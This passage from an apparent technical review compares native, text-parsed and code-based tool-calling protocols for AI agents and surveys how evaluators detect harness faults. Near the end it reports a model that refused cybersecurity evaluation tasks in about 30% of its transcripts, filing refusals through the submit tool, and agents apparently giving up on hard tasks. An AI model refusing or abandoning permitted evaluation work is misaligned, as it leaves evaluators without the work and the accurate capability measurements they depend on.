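Across all four tasks, the agents gave 466 correct answers with native calls and 460 with text, out of 648 each. The gap is less than 1 point, well within the margin of error. The agents took almost the same number of steps (10.4 with native calls and 10.5 with text, on average). Errors followed 1.7% of native tool calls and 2.2% of text ones. The text version was about a fifth cheaper, at $0.067 per item compared with $0.085. Härtel thinks this is because generation stopped as soon as the command was complete.

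Härtel chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this comparison because it was the only model that used the text protocol reliably in trial runs. Mistral Large 3 ran only with native calls, and Llama 3.3 70B did not call tools reliably enough to run as an agent. Leaving out models that struggle with text is reasonable in a study of repository mining, but those models are likely to have the largest gaps between the two protocols.

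### mini-SWE-agent before and after the switch

mini-SWE-agent's move from text to tool calls offers a comparison on longer tasks, though a rough one, given SWE-bench's warning about comparing the two versions. Tabbit's *SWE-bench Leaderboard*, a copy of some of the leaderboard's entries on a browser company's site, includes one model that ran under both versions with the same reasoning level:

| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Version 1.17.2 | Version 2.0.0 |
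|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Protocol | Text-parsed | Native tool calling |
| Temperature | Zero if the model supports the setting | Not set |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Average cost per task | $0.52 | $0.47 |

Tabbit labels its copy as unverified. The 72.8% also appears in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), although the two copies differ on some lower-ranked models.

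The 1-point difference amounts to five tasks. If the two scores are treated as independent, they are compatible with anything from a 4.5-point advantage for text to a 6.5-point advantage for native calls. That range rules out a drop as large as Claude's in *MCPVerse*, but not a loss big enough to move a model several places on a leaderboard. The temperature also changed, and the project makes small fixes and clarifies its prompts between releases. Any of these changes could have hidden a small effect of the protocol or made one appear.

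Scores can differ by more than a point even when the harness has the same name. Vals AI, an evaluation company, also ran mini-SWE-agent for its own SWE-bench leaderboard. Its scores for the top six models in Willison's list differ from the SWE-bench team's by 0.4 to 3.0 points, some higher and some lower. GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% in the Vals AI run at an average cost of $1.45 per task, three times the cost in the SWE-bench team's run. The higher cost suggests that the model reasoned for longer or that the runs differed in some other important way.

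### When the protocol changes whether a model uses its tools

A text protocol can also lower a score by making the model less likely to call a tool, even if it causes no format failures. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found this in small open models. They asked five kinds of question, each in five wordings. In the text loop, the model writes a line such as `CALL ring_count()`, and the harness adds a line with the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also declared the same tools through the native interface for three models.

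In one example, Qwen3-8B has to count the heavy atoms in a molecule. It calls the tool and answers correctly under four of the five wordings. Under the fifth, it starts counting the atoms itself, runs out of tokens and gets the answer wrong.

Accuracy in such a test depends on how often the model makes a call:

~~~
accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)
~~~

Here c is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls a tool and 55% when it doesn't. If it calls one on 90% of questions, its accuracy is about 94%. If it always calls one, its accuracy is 98%. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the questions on which it didn't call one.

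On the molecule questions, the three models made a call 84%, 89% and 90% of the time in the text loop, and 100% of the time with the native interface. A model that called a tool in the text loop was right in at least 97% of cases, so native calls should have improved accuracy by a few points. The wording of the question also stopped mattering there. The following table shows the difference between each model's highest and lowest call rates across the five wordings, in percentage points:

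| Questions about | Qwen3-8B: text / native | Llama-3.1-8B: text / native | Mistral-Small-24B: text / native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 43 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 26 / 0 |
| Graphs | 10 / 1 | 69 / 1 | 6 / 7 |
| Music | 34 / 10 | 48 / 1 | 24 / 23 |
| Tables | 36 / 1 | 45 / 0 | 29 / 63 |
| Mathematics | 9 / 60 | 6 / 0 | 10 / 12 |

With native calling, Llama became steady on every kind of question, but Qwen became much more sensitive to wording in mathematics, and so did Mistral on tables. Mistral's accuracy on tables still rose from 46% to 63%. Native calling also helped Llama stop before reaching its limit on calls. It reached that limit on 61% of table questions in the text loop, compared with 8% with native calling.

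Native calling itself does not account for all of these improvements. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried a different description of the tools in the text loop, with Qwen, Llama and a third model, Phi-4. Call rates on the molecule questions rose to between 94% and 100%, and wording made little difference. An evaluator who had started with that description would have found a much smaller gap. The native runs also allowed up to 128 tokens per step on the molecule, graph and music questions, twice as many as the text loop. But quadrupling the total token budget barely changed how often Qwen and Phi-4 called a tool in the text loop, so a shortage of tokens probably does not explain most of the missed calls.

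The wording of the question could change which of two models scored higher. In the text loop, 4 of the 15 pairs among six models switched order on the molecule questions, with each model in the pair leading by more than 5 points under some wording. No pair switched this way when the models reasoned without tools. A gap measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another prompt with the same meaning.

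### Evidence from newer frontier models

Most recent tests of frontier models compare whole harnesses. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, covers a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. CAIS ran every model in Terminus 2 and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
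| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The differences for the two smaller GPT models, 12 and 15 points, are far too large to be sampling error. The 4-point difference for the full GPT-5.4 could be chance if the runs are treated as independent. Codex has its own editing tool and prompts as well as a different protocol, so these figures are at best a rough guide to the protocol's effect. In Terminus 2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, about 3 points above the figure Anthropic reported for it, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, within 0.2 points of its reported figure. A shared text-based harness can therefore lower scores much more for one company's models than for another's.

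Vals AI found the opposite for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 also did better in mini-SWE-agent, solving 88.6% compared with 85.8% in Claude Code. Vals AI does not say which version of mini-SWE-agent it used, so the protocol is uncertain. Runs in Codex and Claude Code were also much shorter. GPT-5.5 took under two minutes per task in Codex and about seven in mini-SWE-agent, so it may have scored higher in mini-SWE-agent because it worked for longer.

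This benchmark can't show much gain from a better interface for the best current models. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's runs, so its score could rise by at most 3 points.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, using version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard's benchmark to test native JSON calls against tool calls written as Python code. Code matched or beat native calls for 11 of 14 models, and the GPT-5.6 family improved by 10.6%. Code also lets a model chain several calls in one script, so this is not a test of parsing alone, but it does show that native JSON calls are not always the best choice for a recent model. Results in *Natural Language Tools* (2025) and a later replication on 14 models, *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026), also favour a text-based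 alternative.

### Where the gap is large

The model matters most in these results. In *MCPVerse*, with the same prompt and tasks, GPT-5 scored about the same with text as with native calling, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored nearly 27 points lower with text. A gap measured on one model is therefore a poor basis for correcting another's score, even if both come from the same developer, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost almost nothing in Härtel's test. Model size may also matter, as the CAIS figures suggest, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest Qwen model in *MCPVerse*, was the only one of them that did not score lower with text when given the large toolset. Its native score was only 18.9%, so it had few points to lose.

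The number of tools also makes a clear difference. For the six models that Lei and colleagues tested in all four conditions, the average gap grew from 3 points with the small toolset to 15 with the large one. The reason is not obvious, since native tool schemas also become part of the text that the model reads, and the list of tools is long either way. One possible reason is that models follow the rules for writing a call less reliably in the text version, where the rules come before some 44,000 tokens of schemas. Repeating the rules after the schemas would be an easy way to test this.

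The effect of task length is much less certain, and the results by difficulty in *MCPVerse* don't show a consistent pattern. One would expect the gap to grow on longer tasks, because they give format failures more chances to occur and contain more reasoning that can be lost. Between the native runs with the small toolset and the text runs with the large one, GPT-5's score fell by a similar proportion on tasks of one or two steps (from 80.5% to 30.6%) and on the longest tasks (from 55.9% to 20.0%). Kimi K2 fell from 47.5% to zero on the longest tasks but still solved 24.4% of the shortest. Both comparisons mix the effect of the protocol with that of the number of tools.

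Patel and colleagues found that native JSON calls lost 2.3% on average in tests of long context, while code calls held steady, so native calling has no guaranteed advantage as the context grows. *SWE-Touch* reports that models took between 24 and 63 steps on average per SWE-bench Verified task, and on tasks from the same benchmark, the two protocols differed by only 1 point for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent. If a model rarely breaks the format and can retry when it does, the choice of protocol may change scores less on a long task with a single shell tool than on a short one with 200 unfamiliar tools.

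## When plain text or code works better than structured calls

A model that makes a structured call has to follow the rules of a data format while it works on the task. It must escape quotation marks and line breaks, close brackets in the right order, and give every argument the name and type specified in the tool schema. This extra work, the format burden, is negligible for a short command like `ls -la` but grows with the length and complexity of the arguments.

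### One edit in two notations

Suppose an agent has to write a short Python function to a file. In a plain block, the model writes the function as it will appear in the file:

~~~
def log_error(msg):
    with open("app.log", "a") as f:
        f.write(msg + "\n")
~~~

In a JSON argument, the same function becomes a single string:

~~~json
{"content": "def log_error(msg):\n    with open(\"app.log\", \"a\") as f:\n        f.write(msg + \"\\n\")\n"}
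~~~

The JSON version needs ten escapes: three for line breaks, six for quotation marks and one for the backslash in the code itself. Some escaping mistakes break the code but leave the JSON valid. If the model writes `\\n` at the end of a line instead of `\n`, the JSON parses, but the file gets a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break, and Python raises a syntax error.

Patel and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they compared native JSON calls with calls written as Python. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the characters `\n` in their scripts instead of real line breaks, although the prompt warned them not to. Every script longer than one line then failed, and these models scored 20 to 27 points lower with Python than with JSON. The Python was inside a quoted shell command, which was passed in the argument of a native call to an `execute` tool, so the layers of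 quoting probably caused the error. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% with Python and 78.0% with JSON, but across all 14 models the Python average was slightly lower, at 77.0% compared with 78.6% for JSON.

### The 2024 dispute over format restrictions

Researchers were already debating whether required output formats hurt performance before most current models existed. According to *Natural Language Tools*, Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that requiring JSON lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 27.3 points, and that tighter restrictions lowered accuracy further. The company .txt, which makes software for constraining model output, replied that the study's structured prompts differed from its plain ones and left out information the models needed.

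Later tests found smaller effects. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) describes a test by McMillan that covered 11 models, four notations and 9,649 trials on database queries. The notation made no significant difference overall, although individual models' results fell by up to 7.7% or rose by up to 2.7%.

The 2024 result is a poor guide to current agents. It concerned models that had to reason inside the restricted format or skip the reasoning. A model that first reasons in a separate trace only has to follow the format when it writes the call. The objection about unequal prompts remains more relevant, and it applies to the study with the most striking result in favour of text.

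### Natural Language Tools

In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West replaced structured tool calls with a checklist. The prompt describes each tool in ordinary words. The model reasons about which tools are relevant, then writes the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. A program reads the list and runs the tools marked YES, and a separate step writes the reply to the user. In the structured condition, the model used its built-in tool-calling interface.

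The study had two scenarios, a customer service agent for a music venue with seven tools and a mental health assistant with eight. Each scenario had 16 invented user messages. Ten models answered every message five times in each condition, with both an original and a reworded prompt, for a total of 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the expected tools.

| Model | Structured calls | Checklist |
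|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 69.1% | 87.5% |
| Five closed models | 79.6% | 90.2% |
| Five open-weight models | 58.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 72% |

Every model improved, including the reasoning models. GPT-5 gained 6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B 18.

However, the tools took no arguments. The model never had to escape a string or fill in a nested object, so the study can't show that those tasks are a burden. Each trial was also a single message with no history, and the model never had to act on a tool's result. An agent that repairs software works from a history and acts on tool results at almost every step.

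Some of the gain probably comes from the checklist itself, which makes the model consider each tool in turn, whereas a model that makes ordinary calls can overlook one. The paper lists this as one possible explanation and notes that structured calls failed more often when a message needed several tools. The study didn't test a structured call with a yes-or-no field for every tool, which would have separated the effect of the checklist from that of the notation.

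The instructions also differed. With the checklist prompt, the model had to decide whether a topic had come up or was relevant, while with the structured prompt it was supposed to call functions only for topics that were "clearly mentioned". One customer complains that lawn seating sounds expensive and wishes it cost less. The expected answer is the discount tool, but the customer never mentions discounts, so a model that followed the structured prompt literally would have got this wrong.

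As printed in the paper, the reworded structured prompt for the music venue also mistakenly gives the description of the website-questions function to the function that recalls earlier conversations. This error can't explain the main result, because the checklist's advantage was larger with the original prompts (21.2 points) than with the reworded ones (15.4).

For the structured baseline, the study used each closed model's own interface but ran the open-weight models on Together AI, a hosting company. Kimi K2's score of 40% may reflect the host as much as the notation, since many of the same model's calls were lost on a misconfigured vLLM server and the study did not check for such faults. The closed models' average gain of 10.6 points is better evidence for the method, though it still includes the effects of the checklist and the different instructions.

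### Code as the action

Code can replace structured calls in another way. The model writes a short program that does the work of several calls, with loops and conditions where it needs them. People often treat this as a text protocol, but the form of an action and the way it reaches the harness are separate choices:

| | Sent as ordinary text | Sent in a native call |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time | A JSON call in the reply, as in *MCPVerse* | Ordinary native tool calling |
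| A program | A code block, such as the bash block in mini-SWE-agent 1.x | A script as the argument of an execution tool |

A result in favour of code is therefore evidence for text parsing only if the code travelled as text.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and two universities, compared six sets of tools for coding agents. The baseline had only a bash shell. Four others added something to the shell: simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files; a search tool that took questions in ordinary language; a tool for recording hypotheses; or a scratchpad. In the sixth, the model could act only by writing Python. The researchers kept the underlying abilities as similar as they could. Of the 100 Python actions they inspected, 97 did something that agents with only bash could do, and the other three were too broken to interpret.

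Three models attempted 65 software issues ten times with each set of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs. The share of issues solved was similar throughout, but the Python agents took fewer steps:

| Model | Steps per run: bash / Python | Chance of solving an issue five times out of five: bash / Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77 / 46 | 4.6% / 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 / 47 | 29.0% / 26.5% |
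| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 55 | 29.6% / 28.3% |

The paper's abstract gives savings of 41.6% in steps and 56.3% in tokens. Those figures look like the best case, since the steps in this table fall by 40% for Qwen but by only 28% and 31% for the other two models. Another table in the paper lists somewhat lower step counts for bash, which would make the savings even smaller.

Most of the token savings come from the shorter runs, because the model rereads its history fewer times. Claude also wrote less with Python. With bash, it often rewrote a whole file several times before running it. It did this much less with Python, where it could edit and test in one action.

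It isn't clear how the Python reached the harness. Xu and colleagues' illustration shows a block that opens with a `<python>` tag, and the caption describes the agent as writing code blocks "instead of issuing tool calls". This suggests text parsing, but Xu and colleagues never say so, and elsewhere they count the Python actions as tool calls. The study supports code as an efficient way to act but doesn't establish whether the code should be sent as text.

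It also shows that structure can make a task easier for a model. The smallest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, struggled with bash's quoting rules. With bash alone, it averaged 1.64 broken edits and 0.96 malformed commands per run. With the simple file tools, these fell to 0.19 and 0.01, and its chance of solving an issue five times out of five rose from 4.6% to 10.6%. The two stronger models rarely made such mistakes and gained much less. The file tools also raised their input tokens by about 20%, because they now took several steps to do what they had previously combined in one shell command.

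### Code inside native calls

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested code that certainly travelled in native calls. They ran Claude Code and Codex with their usual tools, with bash and tools for reading files, and with a single tool that executes Python or bash. The tasks were 100 software issues from a version of SWE-bench and a set of computation problems. Pass rates differed by less than 3 points between the three toolsets, but costs differed more:

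| Tasks and agent | Cost with the code tool, compared with the cheapest alternative |
|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | −24.6% |
| Computation, Codex | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Software issues, Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Software issues, Codex | −19.9% |

The exception fits the idea of format burden. An agent with only the code tool has to write every file edit as a script, and Claude's output grew with the amount of editing a task required. But most of the extra cost came from tasks on which some or all runs failed.

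Other studies found that code also raised success rates. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared scripts with ordinary MCP calls for three models. Scripts cut token use by 70% to 90%. Success rose by 13.4 points for a Qwen model and 19.3 points for a Nemotron model, while the 2.5-point gain for a Gemma model could be due to chance. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots with a 14% higher success rate and 65% fewer tokens when it acted through code instead of tool calls. Each block of code carried out 2.1 physical actions on average, compared with 0.65 per model call with tool calling. In one case, the model wrote a function that lowered the arm 8 millimetres at a time and stopped if a step went wrong. With tool calling, each step would have needed a separate call.

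Much of this advantage comes from what a program can do and would remain if the program were sent inside a JSON string. It also depends on how many operations a task needs. Patel and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many independent calls at once. With native JSON, it made every call when asked for up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. Its Python scripts still produced every call at those sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 native calls, so JSON itself does not impose such a limit. GPT-5's accuracy with native calls fell once a task needed more than 13. On tasks with 7 to 48 calls, it averaged 71.9% with native calls and 96.9% with Python.

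More structure can save tokens too, if it lets the model read less. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave coding agents tools that work on named parts of a program, such as a single function, instead of whole files. Most models used 12% to 38% fewer tokens.

### Compact notations

If punctuation were the main problem, a notation with less of it should help. Kutschka and Geiger tested two such replacements for JSON on four tool-use benchmarks, using five open-weight model configurations, including Qwen3-32B with and without thinking. TOON replaces most quotation marks and brackets with indentation and tables. TRON defines a repeated structure once and then lists only the values. All the runs used text-parsed protocols, because native interfaces accept calls only in JSON. The results therefore don't compare text with native calling, but they show what happens when a model has to write in an unfamiliar notation.

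When the models read the new notation but still wrote their calls in JSON, TOON cut average token use by up to 18% and TRON by up to 27%. Accuracy usually fell too, by up to 9 points with TOON and 14 with TRON. The effect varied a lot between tasks. Mistral Small's accuracy rose 17 points with TRON on one benchmark, but fell from 89% to 53% with TOON on part of another.

Writing calls in the new notations was harder. On tasks that needed several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. In longer tasks, a call that the harness could not parse led to another round of reasoning, which cancelled out the token savings. Qwen3-32B with thinking used 8% more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and 11% more with TRON. In pilot runs, models that had to put TOON inside a labelled text field wrote JSON instead.

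A model's familiarity with a format seems to matter more than how much punctuation the format uses. JSON is verbose, but models have seen a great deal of it, in tool calls and elsewhere. Python and bash work well as text for the same reason, since both were common in training data long before anyone built agents. Models have not had that exposure to a protocol an evaluator has just invented.

### Which models and tasks favour text

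The case for text is strongest with models whose native calling is weak or missing. In *Natural Language Tools*, DeepSeek R1, which had no built-in tool calling, scored 94% with the checklist, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4. Native support may matter more when a model has to write complete calls with arguments. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) evaluated an Italian model alongside 15 others and used EvalScope to run the Berkeley leaderboard's tool-calling test. They call native tool-calling ability decisive for success on that test.

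Plain text suits choosing from a short list of tools that take no arguments, at least when the prompt makes the model consider every tool. Code suits work that chains or repeats many operations. Long file edits should work better in a plain text block, because they need the most escaping in JSON, but the evidence is mostly indirect. None of these studies had the same model write the same edits as plain text and as JSON with everything else fixed. Large sets of unfamiliar tools favour structured calls, as the drop in text scores in *MCPVerse* showed.

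### Newer call formats

Developers can also reduce the burden within native calling by changing the notation the model writes, as DeepSeek did for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model writes each call as a set of XML-style tags, with one tag for each argument. Text arguments are labeled `string="true"` and written without escapes. Arguments of other types, such as numbers and lists, use JSON. The Python function above would look the same in such a call as in a plain block, and the server could add the ten escapes when it converts the call for the harness.

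DeepSeek says its experiments showed fewer escaping failures and tool-call errors with this format, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because the format removes the step where those failures occur. The format also weakens one argument for using text-parsed protocols with these models, because their native calls already provide unescaped text.

*OpenGCUA* (2026), a project to build open agents that operate computers, reports that OpenAI's guide for such agents now recommends having GPT-6 Astra write short programs, while its examples for the older GPT-5.6 Sol still use a tool for individual mouse and keyboard actions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't say how much of that difference comes from using code. An evaluator who used the older tool for both models would be testing GPT-6 Astra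 in a way OpenAI no longer recommends.

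## How evaluators detect an interface mismatch

Evaluators usually can't tell from a low score whether the model or the harness caused it. Ways of finding out range from printing a single prompt, which takes minutes, to rerunning part of a benchmark under another protocol. The quick checks find specific faults but don't measure their effect on the score. Measuring that effect takes a rerun, which often leaves the cause unclear.

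### Looking at what the model receives

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can apply the chat template to a stored conversation, print the exact token sequence, and compare it with the output of the developer's own software, such as OpenAI's harmony library for gpt-oss. The tool declarations should be in the right message, earlier reasoning traces should be included if the model was trained with them in the prompt, and the prompt should end with the tokens that open the assistant's turn. A printout would have shown that these opening tokens were missing when Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls on vLLM.

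A printout from the first step of a run can miss faults that depend on earlier turns. Kimi's second fault appeared only after the conversation contained a tool call, and a template can delete a reasoning trace only after the model has produced one. A printout from a later step, after several tool results, covers these cases.

An evaluator testing a closed model can see only the request, and sometimes only an inexact copy of it. *Model Providers*, part of the documentation for Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework maintained by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one such case. When Inspect sends a request to Claude through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts, it adds caching markers after logging the request, so the log omits them. These markers should be harmless, but a harness could change something more important at the same point.

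Configuration files can also be misleading. Inspect can emulate tool calling for models or hosts that lack it, by putting the tool schemas inside one XML tag and asking the model to write its calls inside another. This text-parsed protocol is the default for Llama models on Microsoft's Azure AI, so an evaluator who declared tools in the usual way could use it without having chosen it. UK AISI advises evaluators to check for native support first because native tool calling generally works better.

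### Checking that the model reasons and keeps its reasoning

Most interfaces report how many reasoning tokens each response used, so evaluators can easily check whether a model reasoned at all. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows why this check is useful. The institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times per task. It had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. Two models from one developer still used very few reasoning tokens, while two from another used about as many as they used ordinary output tokens. UK AISI did not establish why.

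As with Claude, the check should use a hard task. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts that are easy for them, even at high effort. A setting's name also doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In Inspect, an effort of `none` turns thinking off for Claude Sonnet 5 but leaves it on for Claude Opus 5.5. On some hosts, such as Groq, Inspect omits the setting and the model uses its default. A table of requested settings would list all these runs as having no reasoning.

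Some interfaces don't let a model use tools and reasoning together. For example, GPT-6 Luna can make function calls through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface only with reasoning off. A harness built around that interface could use native tool calling correctly at every step and still test the model without reasoning.

It is harder to check whether the model still receives earlier reasoning traces at later steps. Inspect's `reasoning_history` option can replay all earlier reasoning, only the last trace, or none, or choose automatically (the default). This option controls what Inspect sends, but the developer's rules and the interface determine what the model then reads. For Meta's Muse models, only the Responses interface preserves reasoning between turns.

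Software between the harness and the model can also interfere. LiteLLM, a proxy that gives many models a common interface, lets its operator choose a name for each model. If a Gemini model's name doesn't contain "gemini", LiteLLM can replace the signature that accompanies the model's earlier reasoning with a placeholder, which Google says degrades the model's performance. Inspect avoids this by sending the signature in a second field. In a harness that doesn't do this, renaming a model could lower its score.

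Evaluators can sometimes use token counts to infer what a closed model received. Suppose a step produces 500 reasoning tokens and a 60-token call, and the tool returns 200 tokens of output. The next input should grow by about 760 tokens if the reasoning was kept and by about 260 if it was dropped. This works only if the host counts replayed reasoning as input.

### Counting failures

Next, evaluators can count each model's rejected actions, retries, calls to undefined tools and replies without an action. This count would have revealed gpt-oss-120b's 860 calls to `apply_patch`. Comparing the counts across models helps distinguish an interface mismatch from a broken tool, which should cause errors for every model.

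UK AISI instructed its agents to call a tool in every message, and its harness prompted them to continue whenever they didn't. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that three of the nine models called a tool in less than 75% of their messages, and two of those in less than 50%. The institute suspected that some of these models were giving up on hard tasks, and thought changing the prompts might raise the rates. A low rate alone doesn't show whether an agent has given up or is struggling with the protocol.

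Some failures don't appear in error counts. When Gemini writes a malformed call, LiteLLM reports that the reply ended normally, so Inspect has to detect the failure from the reply itself, for example when it contains neither text nor a tool call. Inspect then retries up to three times and records the number of attempts. A simpler harness would log an empty reply and no error. Even with Inspect, an evaluator who looked only at final replies would miss the retries.

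The results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 agent attempts, and had GPT-5 review logs from several of the benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, GPT-5 found at least one tool failure in 98% of failed runs and in every successful run. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, it found at least one in 90% of failed runs and 84% of successful ones.

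These rates include far more than format failures. On SciCode, the reviewer flagged any tool error, including an attempt to import a forbidden module. Most agents evidently recovered from such errors when they were able to solve the task, so the raw count is a poor measure of how many tasks agents failed because of an interface. In a regression that controlled for the benchmark, model and task, a tool failure was associated with 43% lower odds of success. This isn't a causal estimate, because an attempt that is going badly may produce more errors. Kapoor and colleagues note that testing whether the failures mattered would have required restarting agents from each one with the error corrected, which they could not afford.

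### Why a low error rate does not clear a harness

UK AISI also checked its log of tool-call parsing errors and found a negligible number. But the error count did not reveal that two of the models were barely reasoning, or that the harness did not feed earlier reasoning back to any model. UK AISI presents the omission of earlier reasoning as part of the agent's design and did not test how this affected performance.

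A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can still write perfectly valid commands, so no error counter will register the loss.

A model can have a good tool-call rate without engaging with the task. Another model in the same study called the tool for submitting answers about 60,000 times in only 710 attempts. In about 30% of its transcripts, nearly every message was a refusal, usually written into that tool. The calls were well formed, so the model had one of the better tool-call rates.

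An automated review can miss the same problem, since it finds only what its questions cover. Kapoor and colleagues asked about six things: instruction violations, tool failures, recovery from errors, checking of results, barriers in the environment, and shortcuts. They did not ask whether a model received its earlier reasoning. They also disclose that their agents used OpenAI's older completions interface, which they call suboptimal because the newer one can handle structured output better. If they mean Chat Completions, as seems likely, OpenAI's reasoning models would also have lost their earlier reasoning at every step, and the review could not have detected the loss.

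### Reading transcripts

Reading transcripts can reveal faults that nobody thought to count. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) suggests sampling runs that hit tool errors or token limits, runs that came close to the step limit, and cases in which a model failed easy tasks but solved harder ones. The last group seems especially useful here, because a protocol fault can make a model fail an easy task it would otherwise solve.

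Keyword searches are quick but unreliable. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on security tasks by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but manual reading showed that models often refused in other words. Searching for a parser's error message similarly misses commands that the parser truncated and then ran.

Language models can read more transcripts than people can, at a moderate price. UK AISI paid about £30 to check ten failed transcripts from each of nine models for one kind of statement. The answers were more reliable when it submitted single messages instead of whole transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 2,184 transcripts with a tool called Docent and checked samples of the flagged ones by hand. In those samples, 87% to 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many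 problems the tool missed, which would have required searching long transcripts that had no flag.

The review found two faults in harnesses. The first concerned AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark's instructions were to return an empty answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a success field to "false". Some models followed the harness and explained in the answer field why they were abstaining. A person would have understood these explanations immediately, but the benchmark counted them as attempted answers, which lowered the models' scores.

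The second fault was in TAU-bench, a simulated customer service test. The prompt for the agent in the benchmark's official repository included some worked examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and discarded the results. This fault would have raised scores, so an evaluator who investigated only disappointing results would have had no reason to look for it.

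Lost reasoning is hard to detect from a transcript because the reader may see more than the model did. A log can store every reasoning trace, so a reader at step 20 can follow a plan that the model made at step 3. If the harness dropped the traces, the model had only the commands and their output. It then looks careless when it opens the same file again. To distinguish carelessness from lost reasoning, the reader needs the input that the model received at that step.

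### Which failures to fix

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has guidelines on how evaluators should handle failures. The guidelines sort failures into three kinds (METR, 2024). Spurious failures are easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability. Real failures have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are easy to fix for one task, but the fix could cause problems on others.

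Most interface faults are spurious by this standard. METR's examples include models that fail to follow simple formatting or try to use unavailable tools, prompts that give the wrong syntax for a tool, and harness code that formats past actions incorrectly. When the fault comes from the model's habits, METR expects it to recur in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise to be able to spot and correct it.

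METR tells evaluators to remove spurious failures even when they first appear in the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the single failure and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The third option is the most generous, since an agent whose first command was unreadable might have failed later anyway. Evaluators should make other improvements on a separate set of development tasks, to avoid tuning the harness to the test. METR also asks them to read every test run that fell short of the best score and explain the failure.

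Lost reasoning fits awkwardly into this scheme because its classification depends on the cause, even though the effect on the model could be identical. If a coding error makes the harness drop old traces, that is a bug the evaluator must fix. But METR classes the omission of earlier material to save space as a tradeoff, which the evaluator may address on the development tasks and then leave alone. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* also acknowledges that its approach can underestimate a model when an easily fixable limitation doesn't appear as a specific failure, and overestimate it when evaluators wrongly treat a real failure as spurious.

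METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by them. They also predate most reasoning models.

### Reproducing a known score

If a harness reproduces the developer's published score, the harness probably suits the model reasonably well, at least on that benchmark. Mavrin's results for gpt-oss-20b are an example. A failure to match the score is harder to interpret, because the developer may have used different tasks, limits or reasoning effort. A private test has no published score, so the evaluator can first run the same harness on a public benchmark. METR similarly recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are known.

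Scores from another harness can serve the same purpose. Kapoor and colleagues ran 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and in a general-purpose harness of their own:

| Model | SWE-agent | General-purpose harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 54% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% |
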